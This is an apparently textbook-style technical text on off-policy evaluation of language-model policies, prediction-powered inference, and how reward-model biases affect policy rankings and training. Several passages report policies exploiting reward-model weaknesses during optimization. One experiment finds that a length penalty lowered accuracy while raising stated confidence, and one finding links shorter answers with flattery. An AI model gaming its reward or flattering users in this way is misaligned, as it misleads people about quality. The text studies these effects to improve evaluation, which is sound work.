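In most of the comparisons so far, each policy wrote its own responses and a reward model or another judge scored them. Sometimes a researcher has only a log of prompts, an older policy's responses and people's ratings of those responses. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new policy's value from such a log. With fresh responses, the only unknown is how good each one is, but with a log the researcher also has to account for how the new policy's responses would differ. It would write some of the logged responses more often, others less often, and many that the log doesn't contain.

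The methods come from fields such as medicine and online advertising, where trying a new policy on real people can be expensive or harmful. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that with language models, generating text is usually cheap but reliable ratings are expensive. An old log is therefore useful mainly for its ratings. Agents that act on real systems are an exception, since running them can be slow, expensive or harmful.

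### Three estimators

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) studies systems that receive a context, choose one action and observe the reward for that action only. For a language model, the context is the prompt x and the action is the whole response y. The log has n records, each with a prompt, a response from the logging policy π₀ and a reward r.

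Importance sampling reweights the logged rewards by how much more often the new policy π would have written each response:

V_IS = average of w × r, where w = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)

The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are correct and the logging policy could have written any response the new policy might write.

The direct method uses a reward model's estimate r̂ instead of the logged rewards and averages it over the new policy's responses:

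V_DM = average over prompts of E over y ∼ π(· | x) of r̂(x, y)

Scoring fresh responses with a fixed reward model is a direct-method estimate. It doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities, but the reward model's errors carry over into the estimate. Dudík and colleagues warn that a model fitted to the log may be accurate on the responses the logging policy produced often but inaccurate on those the new policy produces often.

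The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the log to correct it:

V_DR = V_DM + average of w × (r − r̂(x, y))

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New policy's probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| True reward | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Modelled reward | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Importance weight | 0.375 | 3.5 |

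The new policy's true value is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48, while the average reward in the log is only 0.28. The direct method gives 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.44. The reward model is 0.1 too high on the first response and 0.1 too low on the second, so the expected correction is

0.8 × 0.375 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.04

Adding it to 0.44 gives the true value of 0.48. Importance sampling also gives 0.48 on average, but it varies much more in small samples. If a log of ten records contains the second response once instead of the expected twice, importance sampling gives 0.28 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.44. If the log contains it three times, they give 0.68 and 0.52. The doubly robust estimator varies less because its weights multiply only the reward model's errors, which are smaller than the rewards.

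The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it is right on average if either the reward model or the logging probabilities are correct. This guarantee doesn't hold when both are wrong. For example, if the researcher wrongly believes that the logging policy chose each response half the time, the weights become 0.6 and 1.4, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.42, slightly worse than the direct method's 0.44.

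### Why long responses break importance sampling

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the importance weight is the product of the token probability ratios between the new policy and the logging policy. If each token is 5% more probable under the new policy, a 200-token response has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each is 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.00004.

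The weights average 1 over the logging policy's responses, so at most about one response in 17,000 can have a weight that large. A log of 5,000 responses will probably contain none. If it contains one, that response will usually count for more than all the others combined.

The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals the number of records when all the weights are equal. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, if the token ratios are independent, the average squared weight is the product of the average squared token ratios. If each ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, its average square is 1.04. Over a 200-token response, the average squared weight is then 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, so 5,000 logged responses have an effective sample size of about two. With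 ratios of 1.05 and 0.95, the effective sample size would be about 61% of the number of responses, so importance sampling can still work when the policies are very close together.

*VESPO* (2026), a paper on training with data from older policies, also notes that the variance grows exponentially with length. Agents produce even longer records, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that the weights for these records can span several orders of magnitude.

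Training methods often avoid multiplying the token ratios together. One takes their geometric mean, which would be 1.05 in the first example instead of 17,000. Others weight each token by its own ratio. These substitutes can make training more stable, but they no longer estimate the new policy's value. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that a token's ratio corrects the choice of that token but not the text before it, which still comes from the old policy. It bounds the resulting error by A × T² × κ, where A is the largest advantage, T is the number of tokens and κ is an average of the largest KL divergence at each position. With A = 1 and T = 200, the bound guarantees an error below 0.01 only if κ is less than 0.00000025 nats, though the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

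### Reusing human rankings

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) adapts the three estimators to logs of human preferences. Each prompt has L possible responses. The logging policy draws an ordered list of K of them, and a person ranks those K by preference. The policy's value is the probability that the person's favourite is the response the policy listed first.

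Their direct method is model-based. It fits a reward model to the rankings using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists, and predicts how often the new policy's first response would be the favourite. Their importance-sampling estimator is model-free and reweights the logged successes by the probability of each list under the two policies. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches.

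Weighting sets of responses instead of ordered lists also reduces the variance. A person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list, not on their order, so a choice logged under one order also provides information about the other orders. Seven responses can be ordered in 5,040 ways but form only one set, so if every list contains all seven, every set weight is 1.

Suppose a new policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the logged list contains the first two, and the person prefers the first. The set estimator gives the policy a credit of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, then multiplies it by the set's weight. (This formula is exact only when the list contains every possible response. Under the sampling rule in the paper, the policy would put the first response ahead of the second 67% of the time, not 75%.)

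Bhargava and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial problems with seven possible responses. They usually logged 3,000 lists of two responses, and they compared five new policies in each of 50 runs. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust estimator with set weights came closest to the true values. When they added noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became less accurate than importance sampling, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

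To test ranking, they counted how many pairs of policies each estimator put in the wrong order. The direct method was among the best when its reward model had the right form, and the doubly robust estimator with set weights was always among the best. They report that their estimators ranked policies better than the latent rewards that RLHF and DPO optimize. The test suited their estimators because the correct ranking was based on the probability of success, which the estimators were designed to predict. Latent reward is on the log-odds scale, so its mean can rank policies differently from win rate.

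This definition of value also limits what a ranking means, because when K is smaller than L, a policy's first response is compared only with other responses drawn from the same policy. With lists of two, a policy that picks at random between two equally good responses has a value of 50%, whether both are excellent or both are terrible. The measure shows whether a policy's order of preference matches people's, not how good its responses are. This problem disappears when every list contains all possible responses.

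A further test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven responses to each prompt from various language models. Phi-3 served as the logging policy, and the new policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. Importance sampling with set weights had the smallest error for lists of more than two responses, and ordinary importance sampling had the largest error at every list length. The direct method did well with lists of two, but the chance of success in most of those cases was close to 50%, so always guessing 50% would also have done well. The test also restricted both policies to the seven responses for each prompt, whereas in open-ended writing a new policy will usually produce text that isn't in the log.

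### What remains without an explicit reward model

Importance sampling can use a DPO policy's probabilities just as it can any other policy's. If the log contains people's ratings and the logging policy's probabilities, a researcher can calculate V_IS without a reward model. The direct method needs a reward model because it has to assign rewards to responses that nobody rated. The doubly robust estimator needs the same reward estimates, and it reduces to importance sampling if they are all set to zero.

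The implicit reward can't supply the missing rewards. If the logging policy is also the reference policy, the implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the importance weight. Its average over the new policy's responses is again β times the KL divergence, so with β = 1 the direct method would give 0.58 in the two-response example, whatever the true rewards were.

The doubly robust estimator would still be right on average with these implicit rewards if the weights were correct. But its corrections would be larger the further the implicit rewards were from the ratings, so it could easily be noisier than plain importance sampling. The sensible course is to fit an explicit reward model to the ratings in the log. Both this and importance sampling require that someone rated the logged responses.

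### Fresh responses or reweighted logs

Landesberg and Narayan compared the two approaches directly, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B and a deliberately unhelpful policy. GPT-4.1 nano scored every response, and the researchers used a small subset to calibrate its scores to those of GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

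The table shows how often each method put two policies in the right order, averaged over different sample sizes and amounts of GPT-5 scoring. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling, raw weights | 38% |
| Importance sampling, stabilized weights | 47% |
| Best doubly robust estimator | 94.1% |
| Direct method on fresh responses, uncalibrated scores | 90.9% |
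| Direct method on fresh responses, calibrated scores | 94.4% |

The raw weights left an effective sample size of less than 1% for every policy except the copy. The copy reached only 26%, although identical policies should have equal weights, which would give 100%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect that randomness in the services and differences in how the hosted models split text into tokens caused the gap. Researchers who rely on importance sampling should test the weights on an identical policy before trusting them for a different one.

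Stabilizing the weights raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% for the policies that weren't copies, but the ranking stayed near chance. A high effective sample size after stabilization isn't evidence that the estimate is good, because nearly equal weights produce an estimate close to the log's average no matter which new policy is being evaluated.

Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to poor coverage, but that explains only part of it. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region that would contain 90% of the new policy's responses. By their formula, those percentages alone would raise the smallest possible standard error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, but they report a factor of 24 to 61. Most of the increase must come from how unevenly the policies' probabilities match within that region.

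The ranking task was fairly easy for the direct method because four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful policy. GPT-5, not people, set the correct order, so the 94% measures agreement with a stronger model from the same company as the judge. The comparison between methods is still informative because they all had the same target, and it strongly favours generating fresh responses whenever possible.

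### Correcting reward-model scores with a few human labels

Fresh responses remove the need for importance weights but not the reward model's bias. Prediction-powered inference corrects that bias with a small sample of human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general statistical method for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements:

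estimate = mean prediction on the large sample − (mean prediction − mean label) on the labelled sample

This is the doubly robust formula with every weight equal to 1, because the policy under evaluation wrote all the responses.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would approve of a new policy's responses. A reward model, with its scores converted to probabilities, predicts an average approval rate of 70% on 10,000 responses. People rate another 400, chosen at random, and approve of 65%, while the model predicts 72%. The model overestimates approval of these 400 by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 7 = 63%.

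The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(variance of prediction errors/n + variance of predictions/N)

where n = 400 and N = 10,000. If these variances are 0.09 and 0.12, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. The 400 labels alone would give a margin of 4.7 points, and people would have to label about 960 responses to match the combined estimate. The reward model's scores alone would give 70% with a margin of only 0.7 points, a precise interval around a biased estimate. Landesberg and Narayan saw the same problem in their experiment, where nominal 95% intervals from uncalibrated scores never contained the GPT-5 value.

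A poor reward model can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. If its predictions in this example were unrelated to people's ratings, the margin would grow to 5.8 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to model evaluation by multiplying the predictions by a factor λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the labels, and at λ = 1 it follows the original formula. In a test on image classifiers, adding the predictions gave the same precision as having about 50% more human labels.

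The correction requires human labels for responses from the policy under evaluation. In an experiment by Landesberg and Narayan, a calibration based on the logging policy was accurate on average for three of the other policies but overrated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policies answered the same prompts, so only the responses could have caused the failure. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling 50 to 200 responses from each new policy to check whether an old calibration still holds. An average error of zero doesn't show that the reward model is accurate on every kind of prompt, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

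The labelled responses also have to be a random sample, or the researcher has to correct for how they were chosen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts prediction-powered inference with an older method that estimates how often a judge wrongly approves or rejects a response and corrects for those error rates. In a separate test on 9,999 preference pairs, Landesberg and Narayan found that calibrating continuous scores gave intervals about nine times narrower than the error-rate method. But when one side won 30% of the calibration sample and about 51% of the test sample, the calibrated estimate was off by 14 percentage points, while the error-rate method had almost no bias.

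Random sampling can waste labels when a developer already knows which policies are hard to tell apart. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most earlier work assumes the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on previous results. Its method lets a researcher choose the next pair of models based on earlier answers and still calculate valid confidence intervals for the ranking, even if the preference model is wrong.

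### Evaluating agents from logs

An agent's actions change its later observations, so generating one new response to each logged prompt isn't enough. If a new shopping agent clicks on a different product from the old one, the log doesn't contain the page that would have appeared. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) predicts such missing observations with a world model, a network trained on logged episodes to model how the environment responds to actions.

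The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and this repeats until the episode ends. A separate part of the network predicts the reward at each step, and the researchers average the total over many simulated episodes. This is therefore a form of the direct method. It still needs an explicit reward estimate but not the logging policy's probabilities, which may be unavailable if the old agent used a closed model.

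Liu and colleagues tested the method on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. The log importance weights reached magnitudes of 18 to 35 nats, depending on the task. A log weight of 35 nats corresponds to a weight of about 1,600 trillion. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the agents matched their ranking in the real environments. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

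| Method | Mean over six tests | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Importance sampling, normalized weights | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, which learns a Q-function from the log | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The high correlations for normalized importance sampling on some tasks are misleading. Liu and colleagues found that a single episode dominated the weights, and they attribute the correlations to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent. The comparison also used a weak version of the direct method, one whose estimate didn't depend on the new agent's actions.

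The world model's results come from very few comparisons. Five of the six tests ranked five versions of one agent, which chose a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Ranking these versions is much easier than choosing between two good agents, because more random actions make an agent worse. For one of these tests, a household test, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The remaining test ranked ten agents from two training methods and had an interval of 0.23 to 1.00.

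The simulation may also be biased, because it steers each observation towards futures in which the new agent would be likely to take the logged actions. A real web page doesn't depend on what the agent will do after reading it. The steering would cancel out on average if the formula used the full ratio between the two policies' probabilities, but Liu and colleagues leave out the logging policy's probabilities because they treat them as unknown. In their tests, the steering improved the rankings, most clearly for online shopping, where removing it lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.30 in a run with one random seed. They measured only the order of the agents, so the steering's effect on the estimated values is unclear.

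Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulation to narrow down the agents, then running the best ones, or those hardest to tell apart, in the real environment. A developer could also use those live runs for a prediction-powered estimate. For each agent, the developer would simulate the same tasks, calculate the average simulated reward minus the average real reward, and subtract that difference from the agent's average reward over a much larger set of simulated tasks.

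## Testing whether a reward model can judge optimized policies

Human labels for every new policy are expensive, so a developer would like to know in advance whether a reward model will compare policies correctly. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench mostly test how well a reward model orders stored responses, and a reward model that does this well can still rank policies in the wrong order.

### Ordering responses, training policies and ordering policies

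Suppose policy X writes the better response to 55% of prompts and policy Y to the other 45%. One judge picks the wrong response 25% of the time, at random. It gives X a win rate of

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%

so it still ranks X first. Another judge is wrong on only 10% of prompts, but it wrongly prefers Y every time. It gives X a win rate of 55 − 10 = 45% and ranks Y first. The judge with 90% accuracy reverses the order, and the judge with 75% accuracy gets it right.

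For any judge that always picks a winner,

measured win rate of X = true win rate − errors favouring Y + errors favouring X

where each kind of error is a share of all prompts. Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, but the order of the policies depends on their difference. GPT-4's simple prompt had this problem in the DPO paper, which is why it ranked PPO above DPO.

Random errors still reduce X's lead in this example from 5 points to 2.5, so a researcher needs about 3,100 prompts instead of 800 to detect it four times out of five. If the errors are systematic, adding prompts only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

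Selecting the best of a policy's answers, comparing policies, and training a good policy are separate abilities. Imagine a reward model that scores quality perfectly but adds half a point to any answer with a bulleted list. Policy A always writes lists and policy B never does. The reward model picks the best of several answers from either policy, because the bonus applies to all of A's answers and none of B's. Yet it overrates A by half a point when it compares the two policies. A reward model that ranks existing policies correctly may still train a bad one if training leads to overoptimization.

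### Nine reward models and the policies they trained

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested which benchmark results predict the quality of the policy a reward model will train. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of responses from 20 language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, each with 32 responses from a single model.

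To test how well nine reward models worked for training policies, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the preferred response in a training pair, and a response from a randomly drawn rank, the same for every reward model, became the rejected one. The researchers then trained one copy of Llama with DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets, so the policies differed only in the reward model used to build their pairs. Chatbot Arena users compared these policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days.

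The policy trained with Athene-RM-70B came first of the nine, with an Arena score of 1216, and the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward came last, with 1172. With this gap, users would prefer the first policy about 56% of the time. The original Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Larger reward models did not reliably train better policies. Nemotron was the largest of the nine, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 trained a better policy (1204) than the 20-billion-parameter version (1173).

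The best predictor was simple accuracy on the human votes. Frick and colleagues found an overall correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome. It rose to 0.80 when they replaced a reward model's average accuracy with its accuracy in weaker categories, such as hard prompts or mathematics. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 language models in the voting data and compared its ranking with people's. This directly tests how well a reward model orders policies, but scores on the test had almost no correlation with how good a policy the reward model trained. They think whole rankings are too coarse to predict training results. The finding also fits the distinction between judging policies and training them, but nine reward models is a very small sample. By the usual approximation,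 a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value between about −0.66 and 0.66, and a measured correlation of 0.77 with one between about 0.22 and 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one probably did well partly by luck.

In the same voting data, a judge's accuracy on pairs doesn't determine how well it orders policies. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval in the table are standard sets of instructions for language-model judges. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge put all 20 models in the same order as people did.

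| Judge | Agreement with individual votes | Rank correlation over 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (001), Arena-Hard instructions | 62.6% | 0.94 |

All four judges disagreed with about a third of the votes but still ranked the models fairly well, which suggests that many of their errors cancelled out. However, Claude agreed with more votes than Gemini did and produced a worse ranking. The 20 models varied widely in quality, from early open models to GPT-4o, and neighbouring checkpoints from one training run would be much harder to rank. As far as the study's design shows, none of the 20 had been optimized against the judges in the table.

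The experiment involved only mild optimization. The nine policies were trained on a fixed set of responses from the starting model, so they had little opportunity to exploit their reward model's mistakes. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may lead to more overoptimization and so require different qualities in a reward model. Their correctness tests give some support for this. Choosing the best of 32 responses moves a policy only about 2.5 nats of KL divergence from the starting model, but on one coding benchmark many reward models had already begun to choose worse answers as the number of candidates grew.

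### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and compared its scores with results from both best-of-n and PPO. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories. About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. In five categories the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

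The sixth category, Ties, is the most relevant to comparing mean rewards. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it gets extra credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. If it scored "red" far above "green", a policy that answered "red" more often would get a higher mean reward without giving better answers.

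For the best-of-n test, a version of Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected. This is strong evidence that the benchmark identifies reward models that select good responses. However, a high correlation is easier to get when the models range from very weak to very strong, as these did, so a developer choosing among the top five can't expect the same precision.

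RewardBench 2 scores were less closely linked to performance after PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu policy separately with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The policy started at 54.1, and the public version of Tülu trained with DPO scored 60.3. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but a higher score made little difference among reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, whose policies all reached about the same level as the DPO version.

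Some high-scoring reward models did badly. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, such as when a reward model built on Llama's instruction-tuned version trained a Tülu policy. They also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model. They reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, so the results give little evidence of how soon a policy began to decline.

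The advice on lineage applies to training and may be wrong for judging, because a reward model from the policy's own lineage is more likely to share errors with the proxy that trained the policy. The reward model that ranks best for training on a benchmark could therefore be a poor judge.

Lamparth and colleagues summarize two other studies with similar results. Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, optimized a policy against each, and used the other reward models as gold models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues changed how a reward model was trained, which raised its accuracy by at most one point, yet people found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of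 the time, up from 50.9%.

In all these studies, the reward model mainly selects responses or trains a policy. PPE's ranking of 20 models comes closest to using a fixed reward model to compare policies, but PPE uses the ranking to predict training results. None of the studies directly tests whether a reward model can correctly rank a set of heavily optimized policies.

### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

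Developers often find a bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, and try to remove it. They then check the corrected model on stored responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed test set can show whether such a correction will lead to a better policy, even if the test includes the true reward of every stored response.

The proof uses three features of a response, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original reward model adds up all three features, and the corrected one leaves out length. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. The proof then considers four reference policies that differ in how length correlates with the other two features in their responses. If the features are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and β = 1, training raises the mean of each feature by the sum of its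 correlations with the features the reward model adds up, where a feature's correlation with itself is 1. The original reward model therefore raises mean quality by 1 plus the correlation between length and quality, and the corrected one raises it by 1. The table uses 0.2 for a value that the proof allows to vary.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Mean confidence, original → corrected | Mean quality, original → corrected | Effect of the correction |
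|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 → 1.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The correction helps if the reference policy's longer answers tend to be worse. If they tend to be better, it does harm, because rewarding length also raised quality. All four rows use the same test set, true rewards and two reward models, so the test scores don't change between rows either.

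In the paper, "substitution" means a correction that changes another irrelevant feature without improving quality. This definition is broader than the word suggests, and it covers the third row, where confidence falls. The theorem's proof would also work with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, which would make confidence rise from 0.5 to 1.0 instead.

The theorem applies when the test responses have no connection to the reference policy. If they come from that policy and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would do. This is a form of importance sampling, with the same weaknesses. A companion theorem states that a developer can identify all four outcomes by measuring true quality and the other features on responses from the optimized policies, before and after the correction. That follows almost directly from how the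 paper defines the outcomes. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and to know which other features to check.

The result extends to DPO. If a developer applies the same kind of correction to a policy's implicit reward, accuracy on stored pairs can't distinguish the four outcomes either. The paper predicts the same limit for methods that change the DPO loss and retrain, but doesn't prove it separately.

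When a reward model is used only to compare policies, the measured difference between two policies is the true difference plus the difference between the model's average errors on their responses. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and policies A and B have true quality of 1.0 and 1.2. If their answers are equally long, the reward model ranks B first. If A's are one standard deviation longer, A scores 1.5 and ranks first. The reward model's score on a fixed benchmark is the same in both cases, because the benchmark doesn't measure how long A's and B's answers are.

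### A length penalty with an unexpected cost

Lamparth and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in an actual training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, using prompts from UltraFeedback. The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. The reward was

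reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8, so the strongest penalty subtracted 8 points for every 100 extra tokens. They ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds and a KL coefficient of 0.02.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
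| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last measure is the probability that the policy states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. There was no statistically significant change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, or in the policy's tendency to give in when a user disagreed. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

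Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the level of the original Llama model, so the penalty caused the decline in accuracy. It is less clear that the policy switched from length to confidence to earn reward. Shorter answers leave less room for hedging, as the researchers point out, and perhaps less room to work out an answer. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. The experiment also tested only one small policy with one reward model, and it measured factual accuracy rather than overall quality. The exact mechanism matters less for choosing a test than the fact that the damage appeared only in the optimized policy's own answers.

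Length is also related to flattery. Eight models wrote 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A judge that penalizes length could therefore favour a more flattering policy without directly preferring flattery.

### Thirty published corrections

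The same researchers tested a published correction that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When responses to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four of the stronger reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. When the corrected reward models selected from several responses, two did worse than before on AlpacaEval and two did better. One lost 3.6 points of accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

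The pooled correlation between length and score can hide a length bias within each prompt. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 tokens and score 2 and 1, and two answers to another have 300 and 400 tokens and score 2.5 and 1.5. The shorter answer scores one point higher on both prompts, but the pooled correlation is zero because the second prompt has longer answers and higher scores. Policies answer the same prompts, so the bias within each prompt is the one that affects their ranking.

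Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published corrections. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the authors' own re-evaluation. Twelve reported better results on the optimized policy's responses but didn't report enough about other features to rule out side effects. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the optimized policy's quality. No paper in the review measured how confident the optimized policy sounded.

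This doesn't mean that the corrections failed. The researchers devised the standard themselves, and it requires a list of irrelevant features that most papers had no reason to include. Lamparth and two co-authors had helped develop one of the five methods with a decline, and it still improved results for four of five reward models. But the review shows that people usually test corrections on the wrong responses, or on too few of those responses' features.

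Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on at least two reference policies from different lineages, using best-of-n or a short reinforcement-learning run. They recommend having an independent judge assess quality, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside it. They note that even then, a good result rules out side effects only on the measured features.

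### Checking a judge on the policies it compares

For a fixed reward model, the equivalent check is to have people compare responses from the policies it will rank. The direction of the model's errors matters, so the researcher should count separately how often it wrongly favours each policy.

The prediction-powered method can use the same labels to correct the ranking. Suppose people compare X's and Y's responses to 400 randomly chosen prompts, and the judge compares their responses to a much larger set of prompts. If people's choices count as the truth, the expected results are as follows.

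| Method | Win rate of X before correction | After correction | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | – | 55% | ±4.9 points |
| Judge with 25% random errors | 52.5% | 55% | ±4.9 points |
| Judge with 10% errors, all favouring Y | 45% | 55% | ±2.9 points |

The judge with systematic errors was worse before the check but is more useful after it, because its bias is easy to measure and it makes fewer errors overall. The judge with random errors adds almost nothing to the human labels. A developer who can afford labels should therefore prefer an accurate judge with a known bias. Without labels, a less accurate judge whose errors cancel is the better choice, although it is hard to know which kind of judge one has.

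The correction applies only to X and Y, so the researcher has to repeat the check when the policies change. In Meta's character project, reward-model accuracy on new conversations fell nearly to chance within three months.

### Keeping a measure fixed or keeping it valid

A reward model that never changes lets developers compare scores over time, but those scores may gradually stop reflecting quality. Replacing it restores accuracy, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Developers can rescore old policies if they saved the responses, but they can't rescore policies they deleted without saving any, or results that other groups published with the old reward model. They also have to check the new reward model on the old responses, since it may judge recent policies better than the old one did and early policies worse.

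Designers of reward model benchmarks face the same choice. The leading reward models on the original RewardBench scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, so scores on the two can't be compared. But the original had clearly become a poor way to choose among the best reward models. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the quality of the policies they trained with nine reward models, although they had chosen the nine partly for their high RewardBench scores, which would have weakened any positive relationship. PPE's human votes are easier to renew, because the researchers can collect a new set from Chatbot Arena at any time, but each new set contains different prompts and models.

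Whether to replace a reward model depends on how its bias compares with the differences between the policies it ranks. A reward model that overrates new policies by 2 points of win rate will still rank the candidates correctly if they differ by 10 points. If they differ by 1 point, it won't, and the developer needs a better reward model or human labels.

Correcting every comparison with fresh human labels would avoid much of the conflict. The results would then estimate human preference even if the reward model were replaced, though their margin of error would change. The raters, their instructions and the prompts would have to stay comparable, and the corrections would require many labels. At 400 labels per comparison, comparing 40 checkpoints with one baseline would take 16,000.

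It is cheaper to use the frozen reward model for most checkpoints and save human labels for the finalists. Between human checks, a developer can track simple features of the responses without human labels, such as length, stated confidence and formatting. If these features move outside the range covered by the last human check, another check is due. This would probably have flagged Meta's version 12, which used an unusual number of emojis, before the test with users. It wouldn't detect a change in a feature nobody had thought to track, so some human checks should follow a schedule even when the tracked features look normal.
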